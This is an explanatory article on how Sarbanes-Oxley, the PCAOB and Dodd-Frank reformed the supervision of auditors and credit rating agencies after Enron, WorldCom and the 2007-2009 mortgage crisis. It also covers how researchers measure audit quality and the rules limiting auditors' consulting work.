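# Sarbanes-Oxley, the PCAOB and Dodd-Frank: what the reforms of auditors, rating agencies and whistleblowing achieved

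## Auditors, rating agencies and the laws of 2002 and 2010

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 changed, among much else, how the United States government supervises the private firms that vouch for companies, such as auditors and credit rating agencies. Legal scholars call these firms gatekeepers because investors want their approval before trusting a company's accounts or buying its bonds. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and Dodd-Frank after the financial crisis of 2007-2009, when mortgage securities with the highest credit ratings failed in large numbers. Researchers have since tried to establish which reforms improved the checking and which mainly added cost.

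### What auditors and rating agencies do

Federal securities law requires a publicly traded company to hire an independent accounting firm to audit its annual financial statements. The auditors study the company's internal controls, which are the procedures that keep its records accurate, and decide where errors are most likely. They then test a sample of the figures rather than recomputing them all. They match invoices to payments, ask banks and customers to confirm balances, and question managers about estimates such as the value of a long-term contract. Finally, the firm gives an opinion on whether the statements fairly present the company's finances under the accounting rules. A clean opinion offers "reasonable assurance" that the statements contain no material error, meaning none large enough to matter to an investor. The firm may also qualify its opinion, reject the statements, or decline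 to give an opinion.

A credit rating is a grade for the likelihood that a borrower will repay its debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA down to D, and bonds rated BBB- or above count as "investment grade". Analysts at the agency study the borrower's accounts and prospects, a committee votes on the grade, and the agency may revise it for as long as the bond is outstanding. Three agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, dominate the business. A bad rating is harder to prove than a bad audit because a rating is a forecast, while an audit opinion concerns statements about the past. Some AA bonds will default even if the agency graded all of them with care.

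Shareholders, lenders and suppliers rely on audit opinions, while pension funds, insurers and money-market funds rely on credit ratings. For decades regulators also relied on ratings, writing them into the rules on how much capital a bank must hold and which bonds a fund may buy. These rules used grades from agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had recognized for the purpose. A high grade was therefore valuable to a bond's seller even when buyers doubted it.

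Auditors and rating agencies usually earn their fees from the parties they examine. "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client," Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times (2002). He added that an auditor who goes along with everything could end up in jail. The company or bank that sells a bond likewise pays for its rating, an arrangement known as issuer-pays.

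Investors could in principle punish careless auditors and rating agencies by ignoring them, but they cannot see the work. Diligent and lazy auditors issue clean opinions that read much the same. The absence of a scandal does not show that an audit was careful, because the accounts may have been right anyway. Reputation was traditionally thought to solve this problem, since no single client is worth a large firm's good name. That argument is weaker for an individual partner whose pay and standing depend on one big client.

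Gatekeepers also rely on one another. Rating agencies take audited accounts as given, and auditors rely on the company's own controls and on what its managers and lawyers tell them. A clean audit opinion and a sound rating in 2001 therefore gave an investor something closer to one check than two. Moody's and S&P kept Enron at investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy.

### Enron, Arthur Andersen and WorldCom

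Enron, an energy-trading company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. It had used a web of partnerships, some of them run by its own chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to keep debt off its balance sheet and to book gains on what were in substance deals with itself. A committee of Enron's board investigated and presented its findings in *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, the committee calculated that such transactions had raised reported earnings by almost $1 billion in about a year ending with the third quarter of 2001.

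Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and, as the Los Angeles Times reported, another $27 million for consulting. Andersen had also earned $5.7 million for work on the partnerships, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). An internal e-mail from February 2001 suggests that people at the firm were concerned about how Enron disclosed these deals. A week later, according to the committee, an Andersen partner told Enron's audit committee (the directors overseeing its accounts and audit) that the firm had reviewed whether the disclosure was adequate and would sign off.

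The Powers committee concluded that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities". C.E. Andrews, a managing partner at Andersen, called the report a self-review that shifted blame away from Enron's leaders and board. The objection has some force because the committee was part of that board. In January 2002, Antle thought there was not yet enough information to say whether the fees had influenced Andersen's judgement.

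Andersen collapsed before any court tested the theory that consulting fees had compromised its audit of Enron. Its criminal trial concerned only the destruction of Enron documents by its staff when, as a chairman put it at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2002), it was clear that investigators would soon ask for them. Andersen itself disclosed the destruction. Prosecutors released an indictment for obstruction of justice in March 2002, a jury convicted the firm in June, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, too late to save the business. Andersen's collapse left four large firms to audit most big companies.

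Congress might still have done little. The Congressional Research Service (2002), which advises Congress, noted that government agencies and professional bodies already regulated auditors, but that Enron had raised doubts about whether this was adequate. The House and Senate bills proposed different remedies. Then on June 25, 2002, WorldCom, a telephone company and another Andersen client, admitted that it had booked $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as long-term investments. This spread the costs over future years and turned losses into profits. Andersen had approved the accounts, and WorldCom's own internal auditors found the false entries. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on July 21. Four days later both chambers passed the final bill, with three votes against in total, and President George W. Bush signed it on July 30.

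### The collapse of highly rated mortgage securities

Sarbanes-Oxley did little about the rating agencies beyond requiring the SEC to study them. A 2006 law then required agencies to register with the SEC if they wanted official recognition as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs. By then, mortgages were the agencies' main source of growth.

A bank that wanted to sell home loans to investors put thousands of them into a pool and issued bonds backed by the borrowers' payments. It divided the bonds into layers called tranches. Holders of the top tranche were paid first, and holders of the bottom tranche absorbed the first losses, so a rating agency could grade the top tranche AAA even if the loans had gone to people with poor credit. The lower tranches were hard to sell, so banks pooled these as well, in a product called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO),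 and the agencies rated most of the resulting securities AAA. CDOs created a new source of demand for the lower-rated tranches, according to the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. The grades assumed that the tranches in a pool would not all go bad together, but a great many did when house prices fell across the country.

Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, more than half of those it rated. From 2002 to 2007 the three big agencies' combined revenue doubled from under $3 billion to over $6 billion a year. Senator Carl Levin, who led a Senate investigation of the crisis, gave these figures in a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and said of the agencies that "they did it for the money". The revenue is evidence only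 that they had a motive. Levin's subcommittee had better evidence in the agencies' internal documents. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that these showed Moody's and S&P had failed to heed their own warnings about the mortgage market.

The agencies corrected their ratings in bursts. The subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, recorded hundreds of downgrades of subprime mortgage securities within a few days in July 2007. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on warning more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. Holders then sold securities that had lost investment grade, which pushed prices down further. The subcommittee found that inaccurate AAA ratings "constituted a key cause of the financial crisis". HousingWire noted that this was close to the Inquiry Commission's judgement. Dodd-Frank had become law in July 2010, before either body reported.

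### What Congress changed

The table lists the main provisions on gatekeepers and on the people inside companies who deal with them. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to supervise auditors.

| Group | Problem | Reform | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Consulting fees may make a firm reluctant to challenge its client | Sarbanes-Oxley: ban on eight kinds of service to audit clients, including bookkeeping and valuation; audit committee must approve other work in advance | In force; SEC eased some independence rules in 2020 |
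| Auditors | A partner may grow too close to a client | Sarbanes-Oxley: lead and reviewing partners must step aside after five years | In force |
| Auditors | A whole firm may grow too close to a client | Compulsory change of audit firm | Never adopted; Congress ordered a study in 2002 and in 2012 ruled out any such PCAOB rule for newly listed "emerging growth companies" |
| Auditors | Audit staff may hope for a job with the client | Sarbanes-Oxley: one-year gap before a member of the audit team can become a top executive there without costing the firm the audit | In force |
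| Auditors | The profession largely policed itself | Sarbanes-Oxley: PCAOB sets standards, inspects firms and punishes violations | In force; Dodd-Frank added auditors of brokers and dealers |
| Auditors | Weak internal controls let errors and fraud through | Sarbanes-Oxley, Section 404(b): outside auditor reports on the company's controls | Narrowed by exemptions in 2010, 2012 and 2020; SEC proposed wider ones in May 2026 |
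| Audit committees | Managers chose the auditor who checked them | Sarbanes-Oxley: independent directors hire, pay and oversee the auditor | In force |
| Executives | Chiefs could plead ignorance of false accounts | Sarbanes-Oxley: chief executive and finance chief certify each report; Section 404(a) adds a yearly management assessment of controls | In force |
| Executives | Chiefs kept bonuses that rested on false profits | Sarbanes-Oxley: repayment when misconduct leads to a correction of the accounts; Dodd-Frank: recovery even without misconduct | In force; SEC completed the Dodd-Frank rule only in 2022 |
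| Whistleblowers | Employees feared dismissal | Sarbanes-Oxley: legal remedy against retaliation | In force; Supreme Court in 2018 limited a separate Dodd-Frank remedy to people who report to the SEC |
| Whistleblowers | Reporting brought risk and no reward | Dodd-Frank: 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in large SEC cases | In force |
| Rating agencies | Bond sellers choose and pay the agency | Senate plan for a board to assign agencies to mortgage securities and similar products | Dropped; Dodd-Frank ordered a study, and the SEC never adopted the plan |
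| Rating agencies | Federal rules pushed investors to rely on ratings | Dodd-Frank: removal of ratings from those rules | Adopted, over several years |
| Rating agencies | Investors rarely won suits over bad ratings | Dodd-Frank: easier suits, and liability for ratings quoted in bond prospectuses | Partly blocked; from 2010 the SEC let issuers of asset-backed bonds leave ratings out |
| Rating agencies | Light supervision | Dodd-Frank: an SEC office that examines each registered agency every year | In force |

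Neither law stopped auditors and rating agencies from charging the companies they assess. Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors, but the company still pays the auditor. Insurance Journal reported that Dodd-Frank did little to change what critics saw as the built-in conflict of interest in ratings. The Senate subcommittee suggested that the SEC rank the agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, to give them a reason to be careful.

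### The PCAOB's legal position

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up the PCAOB as a nonprofit corporation, not a government agency. The SEC appoints its five full-time members, exactly two of whom must be certified public accountants by training. The SEC must also approve the Board's rules and budget, and may cancel or change its penalties. The Board's money comes from a yearly fee on listed companies and, since Dodd-Frank, on brokers and dealers. Companies pay their part of the bill in proportion to their market value, and brokers and dealers pay theirs in proportion to their net capital. Audit firms pay only registration and annual fees that cover the cost of paperwork. Their fines go to scholarships for accounting students, so fines do not add to the Board's budget.

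An accounting firm, Beckstead and Watts, and a free-market group challenged this arrangement in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2010. Under the Act, the SEC could remove a Board member only for good cause, and the Justices assumed that the President could remove an SEC commissioner only for good cause. The Court held, five to four, that these two layers of protection left the President too little power to see that officials carry out the laws, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of the case. It struck down the Board members' protection but left the rest of the Act in force. The Court also rejected the challengers' argument that the SEC had no power to appoint the members, according to Ballotpedia's page on the case.

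Since the ruling, the SEC has been able to dismiss Board members at will, and in 2021 it removed the chairman, William Duhnke. The Board is therefore more independent of the accounting firms than of the SEC's leadership. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the Board and given its work to the SEC, but the provision was dropped in the Senate.

Regulators are now loosening several of the rules. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt all newly listed domestic companies from the auditor's report on internal controls for at least five years, according to EIN Presswire's *Quarterly SEC Round-Up* (2026). In June the PCAOB proposed to withdraw some quality-control standards it had adopted in 2024. *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026) reported that one of them required the largest audit firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their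 quality-control systems. By late August the Board was reorganizing its staff and planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

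## How researchers measure better auditing and better ratings

Audit quality is the probability that an auditor finds a material error in a company's accounts and reports it. An auditor who finds 80 percent of such errors and reports 90 percent of those has an audit quality of 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. Investors cannot observe either rate, and a lazy auditor's weakness shows only when the accounts contain a material error.

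Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, argue that auditors should be judged over many audits, by how often the accounts they approved turn out to be wrong. Regulators tend to judge the work itself, because they hold managers mainly responsible for the accounts. Judging auditors by the accounts is also difficult because, as DeFond and Zhang (2014) point out in *A review of archival auditing research*, audit quality is "inextricably intertwined" with the quality of the client's own reporting. A company with honest managers and good bookkeepers publishes sound accounts whoever audits them.

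### Restatements and the errors nobody finds

A restatement is a company's formal correction of accounts it has already published. It is the most direct evidence of a failed audit, because an auditor approved accounts that contained an error. Researchers often count only "Big R" restatements, in which the error is so serious that the company must reissue the old accounts. Restatement counts leave out errors that nobody discovers.

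Suppose 1,000 companies publish accounts, 200 of those accounts contain a material error, and half of the errors later come to light, leading to 100 restatements. After a reform, restatements fall to 50. The table shows two ways this could happen, and a third case in which restatements rise.

| Situation | Accounts with a material error | Share found later | Restatements | Errors never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
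| Before the reform | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Errors halve | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Detection halves | 200 | 25% | 50 | 150 |
| Errors fall, detection improves | 150 | 80% | 120 | 30 |

Restatements fall by half if either errors or detection halves, but if detection halves, investors are worse off than before. In the last row, the accounts improve and restatements rise. Something like this may have happened after Sarbanes-Oxley passed in 2002, when US restatements rose steeply and then fell just as steeply. Coates and Srinivasan report in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014) that researchers mostly attribute the rise to greater vigilance.

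Even a real fall in errors may not be the result of better auditing. If 250 companies draft accounts with a material error and auditors correct 20 percent of them, 200 still contain an error when published. That number could fall to 100 because auditors now correct 60 percent, or because only 125 companies make an error in their drafts and auditors still correct 20 percent.

The number of lawsuits against auditors can fall for reasons other than better audits. In *The Changing Landscape of Auditors’ Liability*, Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020) found that shareholders were suing auditors less often and that judges were dismissing more of the suits. Their tests indicated that better audits could not be the only reason, so they also examined Supreme Court decisions that had narrowed the law.

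Researchers need to know how many errors stay hidden to tell the rows of the table apart. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied this using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which forced all of its clients to hire new auditors. A new auditor has little reason to cover up a predecessor's mistakes, so the extra errors discovered at former Andersen clients indicate how many normally go unnoticed. According to Doxey and colleagues, they estimated that 41 percent of companies were materially misstating their accounts before Sarbanes-Oxley and that 10 percent were committing securities fraud. It is unclear whether the estimates hold for other periods.

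Other methods give very different answers. Anastasia Zakolyukina modelled chief executives' incentives to manipulate earnings and estimated that between 2 and 22 percent of them do so in a given year. Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg surveyed executives at large US companies, and none admitted to fraudulent accounts in the last five years when asked directly. They also ran a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list are true of them, so nobody has to confess to a particular one. It gave an estimate of 12.4 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.2 to 23.6 percent.

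Doxey and colleagues, one of whom holds a professorship named after the audit firm Ernst & Young, doubt that so much stays hidden. Short sellers, trial lawyers, internal auditors and regulators all have reasons to look for errors. PCAOB inspectors found 4,412 deficient audits between 2004 and 2021 but uncovered only 233 restatements. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because inspectors review parts of the auditor's work and do not audit the company again.

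### Other measures of auditing

Managers can flatter profits without breaking any accounting rule, and such cases never lead to a restatement. Researchers therefore also study accruals, which are the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations brought in. A company that sells goods on credit in December records the profit before it has the money. Many accruals rest on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. The difficulty is that growing companies have large accruals for innocent reasons. The modified Jones model estimates what is normal by fitting a regression to all companies in one industry and year:

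TAₜ / Aₜ₋₁ = β₁(1 / Aₜ₋₁) + β₂(ΔREVₜ − ΔRECₜ) / Aₜ₋₁ + β₃PPEₜ / Aₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here TA is total accruals, A is total assets, ΔREV is the change in sales, ΔREC is the change in what customers owe, and PPE is property, plant and equipment, included because depreciation is an accrual. Researchers subtract ΔREC because managers who invent sales usually book them as credit sales, and the invented growth would otherwise count as normal in the model.

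The residual, ε, is the part of accruals that sales and equipment do not account for, which researchers call discretionary accruals. A company with assets of $100 million, a profit of $8 million and operating cash flow of $3 million has accruals of $5 million, or 5 percent of assets. If the regression predicts 2 percent for such a company, the residual is 3 percent, or $3 million of profit that managers may have created through accounting choices. Many studies ignore the sign of the residual, since managers may also hide profit in a good year to report later.

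A large residual can equally mean that the business is unusual. In a draft study, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, the accounting researcher Daniel Aobdia notes that the original Jones model explains little of the variation in accruals, and that total accruals are usually better at picking out companies that the SEC later punished. Versions of the regression also differ. Aobdia's uses the whole change in sales and adds the company's return on assets.

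A simpler warning sign is a profit just above zero, which may mean managers inflated the figures to avoid reporting a loss. Aobdia cites a survey of 401 finance chiefs in which 40 percent said they would book revenue a quarter early to hit a target if the rules allowed either quarter.

Auditors issue a going-concern opinion when they have substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year. Clients dislike these opinions and are more likely to change auditors after one, so many researchers treat them as a sign that the auditor is independent. But an auditor may also issue one to reduce the risk of a lawsuit, and then do less work. Most companies that receive a going-concern opinion do not go bankrupt.

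Reported material weaknesses, the serious flaws in internal controls that companies must disclose, are as ambiguous a measure as restatements. Coates and Srinivasan report that auditors found controls ineffective at 16.9 percent of the companies they checked in 2005 and at 2.4 percent in 2010. Controls may have improved, but the PCAOB also relaxed its standard for these audits in 2007.

Some researchers ask instead whether investors believe the accounts. They measure how strongly share prices react when a company announces earnings that differ from analysts' forecasts:

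CAR = α + β × UE + ε

CAR is the share's return over the few days around the announcement, minus the return expected given how the market moved. UE, the earnings surprise, is actual earnings per share minus the forecast, divided by the share price. If β is 2, a surprise worth 1 percent of the share price moves the price by 2 percent. A higher β after a reform may mean that investors trust reported earnings more, though they can be wrong to do so, as Enron's investors were. A higher β may also mean that investors expect the extra profit to last longer, or that interest rates have fallen.

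Inspection findings are the closest researchers get to observing the auditor's work directly. PCAOB inspectors read the files of selected audits, question the staff and record a deficiency if the auditor did not do enough work to support the opinion. They can therefore fault a poor audit even when the accounts are accurate. But they choose riskier audits, look mainly at the most critical areas, and don't grade audits that pass. A rising deficiency rate may mean that audits got worse, that inspectors became stricter or that they picked harder cases. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, disputes that a deficiency means a failed audit. In an article on the website of NACD, an association of company directors, it counted 4,668 inspections of large firms' audits from 2009 to 2022. Inspectors faulted 31 percent of the audits, and fewer than 1 percent led to a Big R restatement.

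### Do the measures agree?

Aobdia compared the academic measures with inspectors' judgements, using confidential PCAOB data that named the inspected companies. The draft covers 3,997 audits for fiscal years 2003 to 2012, of which inspectors found 27 percent deficient. He tested whether each measure predicted a deficiency after allowing for the client's size, complexity, finances and other traits. A restatement raised the probability of a deficiency by about 11 percentage points and a small profit by about 7. Large accruals in either direction also predicted deficiencies. Audits that ended in a going-concern opinion were more likely to be deficient, the opposite of what many researchers had assumed. Together, the measures explained only 6 to 15 percent of the variation in inspection results.

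Aobdia's published study, *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, added audit firms' internal inspections as a second yardstick. Of fifteen academic measures, only three were significantly associated with both yardsticks: restatements, profits at or just above zero, and audit fees. Seven were associated with one yardstick and five with neither. Fees are hard to interpret because a high fee can pay for more hours of work or for the risk of a troublesome client.

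The firms' internal inspections are also an imperfect measure of audit quality. Aobdia and Petacchi found in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* that staff can often predict which audits their firm will review and work harder on those, which makes a good rating more likely. Partners at large firms have told researchers that they cannot predict which audits the PCAOB will inspect.

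In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021) ran a similar test using accusations against auditors instead of inspections. They collected the alleged failings of auditors in 141 SEC cases and 153 shareholder lawsuits that judges had not dismissed, and compared these with cases where the SEC or shareholders had accused a company's managers but not its auditor. Restatements again did best, predicting all six of the most common accusations, including too little evidence and a lack of independence. Companies reporting small profits were less likely to have an accused auditor, the opposite of what that measure should show. Auditors settled the lawsuits, so nobody knows how many of the claims would have held up in court. The result for restatements may also be partly circular, because a restatement often draws the SEC and lawyers to a company.

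### Measures of credit ratings

Researchers can eventually check ratings against defaults, but they have no comparable check for most audits. A missed default is a bond that had a good grade, usually investment grade, at a set time before it defaulted. A false warning is a bond that had a poor grade but did not default within the chosen period. Researchers express missed defaults as a share of all defaults, and false warnings as a share of all bonds that did not default.

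Researchers need to measure both the defaults a rating agency missed and its false warnings. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 bonds default within a year and that 8 of the 20 were rated investment grade at the start. The agency missed 40 percent of defaults. If it rated 196 of the 980 survivors below investment grade, its false-warning rate was 20 percent. The agency could cut its missed defaults to 4 by lowering grades across the board, but if that put 392 survivors below investment grade, its false-warning rate would double. It would be harsher but no better at telling good borrowers from bad. The results also depend on the economy, since a recession turns many reasonable grades into missed defaults.

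A third measure is how far the price of the borrower's bonds or shares falls in the days around a downgrade, compared with similar securities. A large fall suggests that the agency told investors something new, but prices can also drop without new information when rules or contracts force holders to sell bonds that lose investment grade. A small fall is also ambiguous, because the agency may have acted only after investors had already marked the price down.

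### Three research designs

To show that a law caused a change in any of these measures, researchers also need to estimate what would have happened without the law.

The most common method measures how companies that a rule affects change after it takes effect. Researchers then subtract the change over the same period in companies the rule does not affect. If restatements fall from 10 to 6 percent of affected companies and from 10 to 8 percent of the others, the estimated effect is a fall of 2 percentage points. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Several researchers compared US companies with British and Canadian ones and concluded that Sarbanes-Oxley had reduced investment. Coates and Srinivasan think these studies probably measured an older trend, because investment by US companies had been falling since 1999 or earlier.

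Another design compares companies just above and below a size threshold. The SEC delayed the internal-control rules for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million. Companies at $74 million and $76 million should be much alike apart from the rule, so the rule probably explains a sudden jump in audit fees at the threshold. But the result is weak evidence about a company worth $10 billion, and it can mislead if some companies hold their float down to stay exempt.

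The third design uses staggered introduction. Regulators sometimes apply a rule to different groups in different years, as the SEC did when it phased in the control rules for small and foreign companies. Researchers can then check whether the same change follows each start date, because coincidence might explain one such change but is unlikely to explain them all. Coates and Srinivasan consider this perhaps the best available design, but they note that regulators rarely introduce rules in several independent steps.

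Sarbanes-Oxley as a whole offers none of these opportunities. After reviewing more than 120 studies, Coates and Srinivasan concluded that researchers could not yet say whether the Act's benefits exceeded its costs. The Act applied to all large listed companies, so there is no comparable group outside it. Stock exchanges changed their own governance rules at about the same time, and investors who had just lived through Enron and WorldCom would have demanded more care anyway. The Act's provisions also reinforce one another, so it is hard to credit an improvement to any one of them.

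Some researchers tried to avoid the problem by measuring how share prices moved as Congress debated the bill. One found that prices fell on the key dates, while several others found that they rose. Christian Leuz, an accounting professor, pointed out that unrelated bad news came out on some of those dates. Investors in 2002 also could not have known that the PCAOB would relax the control rules five years later.

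The reforms' direct costs are easier to study than their benefits, because companies know what they pay for audits but nobody can count any frauds the reforms prevented. Coates and Srinivasan suggest that regulators make future rules easier to evaluate by randomizing which companies they apply to. The SEC did this in 2005, when it suspended some limits on short selling for the stocks of about a thousand companies. It ranked the 3,000 largest companies by trading volume, picked every third one, and left the rest as a control group.

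## Limits on consulting for audit clients

Audit firms have sold their clients other services for about a century. They were installing factory cost systems in the 1910s, and by 1969 such work made up about a fourth of Arthur Andersen's business, according to *Non-Audit Services and Financial Reporting Quality* (Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2013). The SEC raised concerns about these services as early as 1957. Between 1993 and 1999, their sales grew by 26 percent a year, while audit sales grew by 9 percent, according to *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

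Critics fear that consulting income gives an auditor more to lose by objecting to a client's accounts. Suppose a client wants its auditor to accept a doubtful profit figure. The auditor expects to earn $1 million from the client's future audits and sees a 30 percent chance of losing the client by objecting, so objecting costs $0.3 million on average. Accepting the figure carries a 5 percent chance that the error comes out and costs the firm $12 million in lawsuits and lost reputation, or $0.6 million on average, so even a selfish auditor would object. But if the firm also expects to earn $3 million from consulting for the client, objecting costs 30 percent of $4 million, or $1.2 million, and a selfish auditor would accept.

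Some consulting creates a second problem, because a firm that designs a client's accounting software or values its assets must later check its own work.

Audit firms reply that consulting teaches them about the client, since someone who has installed a company's inventory system knows where it is likely to go wrong. The firms add that lawsuits and the risk to their reputation keep them honest.

Consulting could make an auditor both better informed and more biased, so both sides of the debate could be right. Suppose it raises the share of errors the auditor finds from 80 to 90 percent but lowers the share of those it reports from 90 to 80 percent. The auditor would still report 72 percent of all errors, and a researcher would find no effect on audit quality.

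### The American and European rules

In February 2001, before Enron collapsed, the SEC began restricting several services that auditors provided to their audit clients. It gave firms until August 2002 to end some valuation and internal audit work, and it made companies publish what they paid their auditors. The U.S. Congress turned these restrictions into a statutory ban in Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and removed many of the exceptions. In 2014 the European Union adopted a longer list of banned services for "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers.

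| Service to an audit client | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and preparing accounts | Ban | Ban |
| Designing or installing financial information systems | Ban | Ban, which also covers the year before the first audited year |
| Valuation | Ban | Ban; member states may allow work with no material effect on the accounts |
| Actuarial work | Ban | Ban on actuarial valuations |
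| Internal audit | Ban | Ban |
| Management functions and human resources | Ban | Ban on management decisions and on some personnel work |
| Broking, investment advice and investment banking | Ban | Ban on dealing in the client's shares and on most financing advice |
| Legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit | Ban | Ban on acting as general counsel, negotiator or advocate |
| Payroll | Not on the list | Ban |
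| Tax advice and tax returns | Legal with approval | Ban; member states may allow work with no material effect on the accounts |
| Total fees for legal services of other kinds | No limit | 70 percent of average audit fees |

The SEC's 2003 rules, *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, allow an auditor to do the first five kinds of otherwise banned work if it is reasonable to conclude that the results will not be part of its audit.

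The client's audit committee must approve any other service in advance, including tax work. Congress exempted small jobs from advance approval if the company did not recognize them as non-audit work at the time, they total no more than 5 percent of what it pays its auditor that year, and the committee approves them before the audit ends. The committee is therefore the only check on how much permitted consulting a company buys from its auditor.

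Congress also addressed the risk that auditors could be hoping for a job with the client, and that former auditors could know how to steer their old colleagues away from a problem. Under Section 206, a firm may not audit a company if its chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on that audit for the firm during the year before the current audit began. The SEC extended this cooling-off period to others who oversee the company's financial reporting, but exempted most people who had spent ten hours or less on the audit. A one-year gap would not have affected Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, who left Andersen for Enron in 1991 and took the post years later.

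The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) caps what an auditor may earn from non-audit services, on the view that both the amount a client pays and the mix of services it buys can threaten independence. The cap applies from the fourth consecutive year in which an auditor sells non-audit services to the client (European Commission, 2014). If the audit cost €9 million, €10 million and €11 million in the last three years, the auditor may earn at most €7 million from other permitted services this year. Fees for work required by law do not count toward the cap. If Enron's audit fees had held steady at the $25 million it paid in 2000, the same cap would have limited its other purchases from Andersen to $17.5 million instead of $27 million.

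A separate rule limits an audit firm's dependence on one client. If a client provides more than 15 percent of the firm's income for three years in a row, the firm must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. If the share stays above 15 percent, the committee must decide whether the firm may continue the audit, for two more years at most. Britain's version of the regulation, *Conditions for carrying out statutory audit of public interest entities*, keeps these limits. The Polish audit regulator, PANA, described the cap and the ban as a coherent system of safeguards in *Limit on audit firm fees according to EU Regulation No. 537/2014* (2026).

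American auditors opposed the European rules. Cindy Fornelli, who led the Center for Audit Quality, told the Journal of Accountancy (2014) that there was "little evidence" that non-audit fees harmed financial reporting.

### The dispute over the evidence

The fee disclosures that began in February 2001 gave researchers their first recent data. *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used disclosures from 3,074 nonfinancial companies. More than 95 percent of them had bought other services from their auditor, and these services made up about half of the fees the average company paid its auditor. The SEC had believed that only about a quarter of audit clients bought such services.

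The researchers looked for signs that auditors who sold more consulting were more lenient. They examined companies whose earnings landed within a cent of analysts' forecasts, because a manager who is a cent short can often make up the difference through an accounting choice. Companies with high non-audit fees were less likely to fall just short and more likely to match the forecast or beat it by a cent. The chance of matching it or beating it by a cent was 8 percent higher in the quarter of companies with the largest share of fees from non-audit services than in the quarter with the smallest. Companies with high non-audit fees also had larger discretionary accruals, but they were no more likely to report a small rise in earnings over the previous year. Karen Nelson thought the effect appeared only for forecasts because investors at the time cared more about them. She also said the team could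 not rule out that consulting taught auditors something useful.

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, repeated the tests with different methods and reached a different conclusion. The accruals results changed when they adjusted discretionary accruals for each company's financial performance, since an unusually good or bad year can distort them. They also found no statistically significant link between fees and meeting forecasts. David Larcker and Scott Richardson studied more than 5,000 company-years from 2000 and 2001, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners*, and at first found the same link with accruals as Frankel and colleagues. When they sorted the companies into groups that behaved alike, the link held for only about 8.5 percent of the sample. If that is right,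 the conflict of interest affects a small group of companies, and an average across the whole sample hides it.

Other researchers used measures that involve the auditor more directly. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, tested whether auditors who earned more from a struggling client were less willing to warn that it might not survive. They found no link with non-audit fees, audit fees or the total, and concluded that auditors cared more about lawsuits and reputation than about the extra income. Evidence from after the ban is similar. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* examined the last audits of 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013 and found no significant relation between fees and warnings. But Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors with higher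 non-audit fees issued fewer warnings. This might mean that the auditors were timid, or that they knew their clients well enough to avoid false alarms.

*Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) comes closest to testing the services that Congress banned. It used fee data for 1995 to 2000 obtained from the audit firms. According to a news report from the time, *Study: Tax Work Doesn't Compromise Auditor Objectivity*, it compared 382 companies that had restated their accounts with 443 similar companies that had not. Companies that bought financial information systems or internal audit work from their auditor, both of which Congress banned, were not significantly more likely to restate. Companies that bought tax services, which Congress left legal, were less likely to restate. Only a mixed category of unspecified services had some association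 with more restatements, mainly among larger companies.

The tax result may mean that tax specialists find errors that auditors miss, or that careful companies buy more tax advice. Nearly all of this research is open to the same doubt, because companies choose how much to buy from their auditor.

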